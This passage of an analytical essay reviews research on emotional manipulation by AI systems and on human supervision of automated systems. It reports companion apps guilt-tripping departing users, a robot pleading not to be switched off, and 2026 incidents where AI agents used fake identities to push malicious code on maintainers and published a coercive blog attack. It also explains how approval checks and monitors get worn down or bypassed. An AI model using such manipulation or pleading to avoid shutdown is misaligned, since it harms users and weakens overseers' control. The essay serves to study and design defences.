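Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with changes in belief and behaviour. In the corrected version of their paper, which fixes a data-filtering error, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. Disparaging other people, or making participants doubt their surroundings, was associated with more change in belief. They describe this analysis as exploratory and did not adjust it for the number of correlations they tested, so some of these results could be due to chance.

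The correlations don't establish that fear backfires, because the model chose when to use it and may have done so when someone was already resisting. Suppose half of open-minded participants change their view, compared with a tenth of stubborn ones, whether or not the model uses fear. If the model uses fear far more often with the stubborn participants, fear will be correlated with less persuasion even though it has no effect.

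| | Model used fear | Model did not use fear |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded people who changed their view | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Stubborn people who changed their view | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| Everyone who changed their view | 16 of 80 (20%) | 44 of 120 (37%) |

In the bottom row, fear looks harmful to persuasion even though it had no effect on anyone. Similarly, the model may have disparaged its opponents mostly when a participant had already begun to agree. The comparison between the two versions of the model is better evidence because researchers randomly assigned participants to them, but it combines all eight tactics. They could separate the tactics' effects by randomly deciding before each conversation whether the model may use a particular one, such as fear.

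### Hidden aims and psychological tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also tested whether psychological tactics add to the effect of a hidden aim. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI systems. A neutral system tried to help the user, a manipulative one secretly tried to steer the user towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. Participants rated one good option and three harmful ones before and after the conversation.

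| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral system | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8 percent for the neutral system and 62.3 percent for the hidden aim, but the pattern is the same.)

The tactics apparently did not make people switch more often, but they may have made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 percent of those who talked to the system with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 percent for the system with only a hidden aim.

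This is weak evidence about fear or guilt, because the system mostly chose pleasant tactics. In replies about financial decisions, it tried to make people feel good 30 percent of the time and used guilt only 2.4 percent of the time. In replies about emotional decisions, the figures were 46 and 5.1 percent. "Emotional" here describes the topic of the decision, such as how to handle a conflict, not the method of persuasion.

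The participants also don't seem to have acted against their judgement. After the conversation, they gave higher ratings to the options that the system was secretly promoting, and most thought it had been helpful. They had trusted a dishonest adviser, which a calm person can easily do. Their choices were hypothetical, too, so following the advice had no real consequences for them.

*When LLMs Manipulate* compares emotional pressure with other tactics more directly. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks in which an AI system made suggestions. Some suggestions came with an appeal to authority, and others with fear, scarcity or time pressure. The researchers scored people's responses on an index from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.58 for authority, 0.53 for emotional urgency and 0.22 for neutral suggestions.

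However, these scores don't reveal how many more people complied, because the index combines three things:

index = a₁ × compliance + a₂ × (1 − trust calibration) + a₃ × emotional reactivity

Asif and colleagues do not give the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ in their index. If each is one third, and emotional reactivity rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the index rises by 0.30 even if nobody's compliance or trust changes. That is nearly all of the difference in score between emotional urgency and neutral suggestions. An upsetting message could score highly just because it upset people. The researchers recorded whether each person followed each suggestion, so separate compliance rates would be much more informative.

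### Saying goodbye to an AI companion

Companion apps let people chat with an AI character as a friend or romantic partner. People can say they are leaving a chat and then change their minds, so the decision to leave is more like a refusal than an opinion about policy is. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how the apps respond when a user says goodbye, and whether the response keeps people talking.

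The researchers first tested six popular apps. Another AI model played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers checked the 1,200 replies for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that the user would miss out on something. The share of manipulative replies ranged from 59 percent for PolyBuzz to zero for Flourish, a wellbeing app.

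The researchers report an overall rate of 37.4 percent, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31 percent. Some accounts of the work give 43 percent, which doesn't match these counts.

Three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults followed. In one, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. Each person received a randomly assigned reply.

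| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Said there was one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Described grabbing them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Said they were leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Said "I need you" and asked them not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

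Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing had the largest effect, and the increase in messages was more than 14 times the neutral average. In absolute terms, people sent about three more messages and stayed an extra minute and 20 seconds.

The participants had not really decided to leave, so this does not show emotion overriding a decision. The researchers told them to say goodbye after 15 minutes, gave them three messages to choose from, and said they could keep chatting afterwards for as long as they liked. Someone with no plans might reasonably stay to hear one more thing.

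Some of the extra engagement came from people who were repeating their refusal rather than giving in. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. One reassured Jessie with "You have been more than enough", and others objected to the message or made fun of it.

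The neutral reply also ended the conversation, while the others invited an answer. An unemotional question, such as what the person thought of the app, might have kept people talking too. Without such a comparison, it's hard to know how much of the effect came from emotion rather than from the invitation to reply.

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they had felt immediately after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the promise of one more thing. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people sent a quick complaint before leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. However, the researchers randomised the replies, not the feelings, and people rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting, so those who had stayed may have inferred from staying that they had been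 curious.

The absence of guilt is not surprising after only 15 minutes of conversation. In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but neither is much like months of daily conversation. A long-term user might find it much harder to leave a companion that asks them to stay, just as people might hesitate to turn off a robot that objects.

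The company also risks losing users when the messages are more forceful. In the last experiment, people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the one about grabbing the user's arm and 70 after "I need you". The promise of one more thing did not put people off, with an average of 43. These results fit reactance theory and suggest that mild curiosity keeps people talking better than a strong emotional appeal does.

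### Whether warnings help people resist

If emotion makes argument powerless, warning people that they are being manipulated should do little good. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, a tool that gives such warnings during a conversation. They had 488 people ask an AI system for advice on a topic such as managing money. The system had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering the person towards high-risk decisions, and could use emotional, cognitive or social pressure.

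About half of the participants got warnings from DISARM after the system's third reply. The warnings labelled the kind of pressure in each message, and participants could click to see which tactic the system had used and what it was trying to achieve. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with warnings moved 3.3 points towards the belief the system was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people without them, which is 78 percent less.

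This is encouraging evidence that information can protect people from manipulation, including some emotional manipulation. In a single session, Smith and colleagues tested all of DISARM's features together, so it is less clear what made the difference. The tool revealed the system's hidden aim as well as its tactics, and learning that advice is meant to make you lose money is a good reason to ignore it, whatever you feel. The study also didn't test warnings about an honest system, so it can't show whether the tool made people better at judging advice or more distrustful in general.

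DISARM also read the manipulative system's own plan, which stated the tactic before each reply. No user would have this advantage outside an experiment. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their automated classifier agreed with the two human judges barely more often than expected by chance, and the judges agreed with each other only moderately.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses the text of a conversation to detect manipulative messages. It appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat and barks when it detects one. The researchers asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with an AI system that used ten scripted manipulations. These included flattery, favouring one brand and pretending to have human memories, and most were not strongly emotional.

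| Help that people received | Followed the AI system's suggestion | Manipulative messages they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| A briefing, and practice at writing a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

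Only the warnings that people could dismiss reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. For example, half of the people without help chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got these warnings. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that these warnings work better than the other kinds of help. Following a suggestion was also not always a mistake, since a suggestion that comes with flattery may still be good.

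People who got the dismissable warnings resisted manipulation more but did not seem to notice it more. They flagged few messages, and afterwards were no more likely than the others to say that the system had been manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that noticing manipulation and resisting it may be separate. But people may see no point in flagging a message that a dog has already barked at, so flagging is a poor measure of noticing in those cases.

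There is better evidence that people can notice manipulation without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people correctly recognised that an AI assistant was steering them towards a product and still often chose it. This could be override, or they may have decided that the product was good enough. Similarly, DISARM's warnings had a larger effect on people's ratings of the system's intentions, which fell by d = 0.84, than on their plans to follow its advice, which fell by d = 0.52.

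Even after a warning, people seldom confronted the system. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM. About 40 percent contained no resistance and 28 percent disputed the advice, while fewer than 5 percent challenged the system's motives. People who went along with the system more often also moved further towards its aim (r = 0.28). As with the correlations for fear, this doesn't show that going along caused the shift, since people who found the advice convincing had less reason to object.

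Warnings may be most useful when they direct attention back to the decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 7,286 people in total, in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation but made them better at telling true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. If this applies to the payments clerk, reminding her, just before she pays, to ring the supplier may help more than telling her that the caller is trying to frighten her.

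## People who supervise automated systems

A person supervising an automated system is in much the same position as the payments clerk. They can refuse a request or stop the system, but that power protects nobody unless they use it. Pressure to give in may come from another person or from the system itself. Most of the time there is no pressure, and the supervisor has to stay alert through hours when nothing goes wrong.

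### A robot that pleaded to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people, mostly students, the chance to switch off a robot they had just been talking to. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them, chosen at random, not to and said it was scared of the dark, but stayed silent with the other 42.

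| | Heard the plea | Heard no plea |
|---|---|---|
| Left the robot on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average delay among those who switched it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The plea clearly affected whether people left the robot on. The difference was about 28 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 13 to 42.

Why people took longer to switch the robot off is less clear. Those who heard the plea took longest, 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until then, compared with 6.2 seconds when it had been chatty and told jokes. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden outburst from a businesslike robot puzzled people, so the extra seconds may reflect confusion more than pity. Delays in the businesslike group also varied so much that a few very slow people could account for most of the difference.

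All 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection.

Pity is an emotion, so this is reasonable evidence that an emotional plea can stop some people from switching off a machine. But before the robot pleaded, nobody had decided to switch it off, and people broke no rule and lost nothing by leaving it on. Anyone who thought the robot might really be afraid also had a reason to leave it on. And because the other robot said nothing, the experiment can't show whether the plea's emotion mattered or whether any objection would have had the same effect.

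In a closer test, researchers would tell participants that they must turn the robot off before leaving the room and ask them to confirm that they will. The robot could then either plead or object unemotionally, for example by saying that it had not finished saving its data.

Instructions may make a large difference. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave the robot the strongest electric shock when instructed to, although they showed compassion for it and felt uncomfortable. In another study, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Compassion did not override the instruction in either study, but this is only partly reassuring because some participants may have obeyed an instruction they thought was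 wrong.

Later research on chatbots has mostly studied weaker forms of the same situation, such as the companion apps that kept people talking after they said goodbye. Ending a chat is a much smaller step than shutting a system down. A larger example came in August 2025, when OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT as it launched a new one. Many users were upset, some because they had grown attached to the model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. But unhappy customers gave the company a good commercial reason to reverse its decision, and no pleas had come from the model itself.

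### Boredom in monitoring

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. For supervisors of automated systems, this is a more common problem than emotional appeals, since most will never hear a machine beg. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators who missed signals. People watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

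In a 2013 study of a modern version of this job, Mary Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time and became less able to stay focused as the session went on.

But distraction did not always lead to poor performance. The second-best participant was distracted for nearly a third of the session, yet scored only 1 percent below the best because he kept checking back at regular intervals. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Helping operators switch their attention back at the right moments may therefore be more realistic than demanding that they concentrate for four hours.

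These operators missed alarms rather than giving in to requests they had decided to refuse. A louder alarm or a shorter shift can help someone who has stopped paying attention, but may do nothing for someone who sees the request and is too frightened to refuse it.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software for a user. Many ask permission before they run a command, and a busy user may see hundreds of these requests in a day. After so many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent.

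According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to say no when considering what the agent should do next.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing harmful.) Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of them and the automated check blocked 89 percent. The published figures imply this breakdown:

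| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline Mackworth found. However, people who click quickly get through more requests, so the testers who reached the fiftieth request may have been less careful from the start.

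The testers may also have been less careful than ordinary users, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with its automated check. But real users could catch dangerous commands at several times the testers' rate of 13.6 percent and still miss many of them.

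The experiment doesn't show that tedium makes people approve commands they have decided to refuse. Nobody asked the testers what they had noticed, and the most likely explanation is that most of them didn't read the command.

Users come closer to giving in when they change their settings. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a common type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users probably did notice the requests and chose the quickest way to end them, as Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors would predict for boredom. But they may have decided calmly that the checks were not worth the interruptions.

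### Two agents that pressured software maintainers

In separate incidents in 2026, two software agents put pressure on maintainers, the people who can accept or refuse changes to a free software project.

The first incident took place in July, during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked AI agents to break into a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs.

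In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI (2026) reported in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

The maintainers had help from an outside developer, who ran other code from the agent in an isolated environment and warned them that the code was malicious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news summary of both organisations' reports. The agent then used a second fake account to endorse its own change, and it was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its computing allowance. The maintainers kept refusing under repeated pressure, but they also had a very good reason to refuse, which came from someone the agent was not pressuring.

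The published accounts describe deception and false endorsements but show little sign of an attempt to frighten anyone. The incident is therefore better evidence about persistence and lying than about strong emotion. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence of how many others would have refused.

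A supervisor who reads an agent's reasoning may not be much better protected. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. They note that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A supervisor can be misled by one without feeling any strong emotion.

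The other incident, in February, was more personal. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code change that an AI agent had submitted. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Anthropic calls the post an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

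Shambaugh did not reverse his refusal. He adds in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers later judged the improvement too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code anyway. His case is closer to the override claim than the AISI incident is, because he had already refused when the agent published an emotional attack on his reputation. As a single case, it shows only that such an attack can fail.

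The post had more effect on bystanders. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He says people who had read his account or the full discussion were less likely to take its side. This is an informal estimate, and people who read both accounts may differ in other ways from those who read one. But the pattern fits the idea that emotional messages work best on people who haven't heard the other side's reasons.

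The agent may not have acted alone. Its anonymous operator later denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. In a follow-up post reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a human posed as an AI. Shambaugh faced much the same pressure in each case.

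AISI discovered its incident because its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, so it would probably have found the incident even if the maintainer had accepted the code. The matplotlib case became public because the agent openly attacked Shambaugh for refusing and he then wrote about it. A maintainer who quietly gave in to an agent might never tell anyone. Accounts of scams tend to leave out the failures instead, since people rarely report the calls they ignored, so neither kind of report can provide a success rate.

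In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started a role-playing game in which one player guards a confined "AI". Some guards have let the AI out, but players usually keep their conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell why.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for supervision and manipulation. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

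Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

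The Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Article 14 gives supervisors the ability to refuse, which the clerk already had. It covers trusting a machine too much in some detail, but doesn't specifically address being frightened, shamed or worn down. Article 5 addresses manipulation, but it focuses on informed decisions. That seems to fit someone whose judgement has changed better than someone who knows exactly what is happening and gives in anyway. Article 14 would probably not have covered either maintainer, because writing code for a charting library is not a high-risk use under the Act.

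### Delays and fixed rules

Safeguards that rely on people recognising pressure have a mixed record. One round of phishing training did not halve clicks on phishing links, and the most successful warning tool had access to the manipulative system's plan. Organisations can instead change the procedure so that the outcome depends less on one person's state of mind at one moment.

A delay should help if the feeling fades before the decision. There is some evidence that feelings fade. In Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment, for example, aroused men's answers returned to normal once they were calm. But there is much less evidence that a delay protects people from a caller who can renew the pressure. An agent that keeps sending messages for as long as its budget lasts can easily wait a day.

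It also matters whether the delay comes before or after the action. Buyers can cancel many American door-to-door sales within three days. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses covered by such rules and reported in 2014 that customers very rarely cancelled. Perhaps most were happy with what they bought. But unlike a right to cancel, a payment that doesn't leave until the next day protects people without requiring them to do anything.

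For supervisors of automated systems, a delay should apply only to approvals. Supervisors should be able to stop a system immediately but should have to wait before restarting it. A delay on stopping would hold up the refusals the safeguard is meant to protect.

Fixed rules are decisions that people make while calm and then make hard to undo. The best evidence that such rules can withstand a strong urge comes from smoking. In an experiment in the Philippines, published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account whose money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 percent signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference lasted in surprise tests at twelve months. The account helped smokers keep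 their resolution despite cravings, though it did so by adding a financial reason to keep it.

The clerk also had a fixed rule, but only her own resolve enforced it, and she broke it. If the payment software had blocked payments to a new account until a colleague recorded the call to the supplier, fear alone would not have been enough for her to send the money.

Claude Code's automated check, for example, should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks. To go ahead, the user must leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally. This deliberate extra step helps prevent careless approvals, but it is less effective against someone who is determined to comply. Many users also switch off permission checks, which suggests that people will remove a safeguard that interrupts them too often.

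Rules may also help by making some arguments irrelevant. Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code because of the project's policy, without having to win an argument about whether the code was good. But a rule that ignores the merits of a request will sometimes block a good one.

### Repeated requests and second approvers

Repetition can defeat even a reliable supervisor, as it could the clerk over thirty calls. With a 2 percent chance of yielding to each improper request, the chance of yielding at least once in 50 independent requests is

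1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Now suppose that two people must both approve the same request, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of yielding. The chance that both yield to any one request is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, so over 50 requests it is

1 − 0.9996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.02

A second approver therefore reduces the risk from 64 percent to about 2 percent, but only if the two people decide independently. The benefit shrinks quickly if the second person is more likely to yield after the first has.

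| Chance that the second person yields if the first has | Risk over 50 requests | Risk over 5 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No second person | 64% | 10% |
| 2% (fully independent) | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 5% |

When two people must approve a request, the second may follow the first for several reasons. Both may hear the same lie and face the same deadline. The second may see the first approval as evidence that the request is genuine, and the first may have taken less care because someone else would check. If the first approver is senior, the second may not want to contradict them.

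In a study reported in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested whether having a partner helps people catch an automated aid's errors in a simulated flight task. Pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem the aid failed to point out, and just as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong. The partners worked together and watched the same displays, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from two people who check separately. But it suggests that simply adding a second person may achieve very little.

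Anthropic's experiment with paid testers allows a rough check of whether a person and a machine make mistakes independently. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the automated check allowed 116. If their mistakes had been independent, about 910 × 116 / 1,053 ≈ 100 commands would have got past both. The actual number was 110, because the automated check also caught most of the commands that people caught. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the automated check blocked alone. A second approver is most useful when they notice different things from the first, perhaps because they have different information or don't deal with the requester at all. In the AISI incident, the outside developer who warned the maintainers had different information and didn't deal with the requester.

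Approvals also need to expire. If the first person's approval stays valid while the requester works on the second, the requester no longer needs both to yield to the same request. Each has a 64 percent chance of yielding at least once in 50 requests, so the chance that both do is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41 percent, even if their decisions are independent.

In the table, cutting the number of requests from 50 to five reduces the risk for a single approver from 64 percent to 10 percent, which suggests that limiting requests is also worthwhile. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same small chance of slipping each time. If 2 percent of supervisors always yield and the rest never do, a limit achieves nothing, because asking the same person 50 times succeeds no more often than asking once. Real people are probably somewhere in between. A limit might have helped in the case of the Uber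 contractor who approved a login after repeated prompts. Fewer requests could also leave people with more attention for each one.

A limit on attempts has to apply to the requested action, regardless of who asks for it. The agent in the AISI test created new identities, so a limit on each account would have given it more attempts with each new identity.

Claude Code stops using its automated check after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the user goes back to approving requests by hand. This lets the user sort out a misunderstanding, but in Anthropic's own experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. For the most dangerous actions, it would be safer for the agent to stop until someone who has not seen the earlier requests reviews the action.
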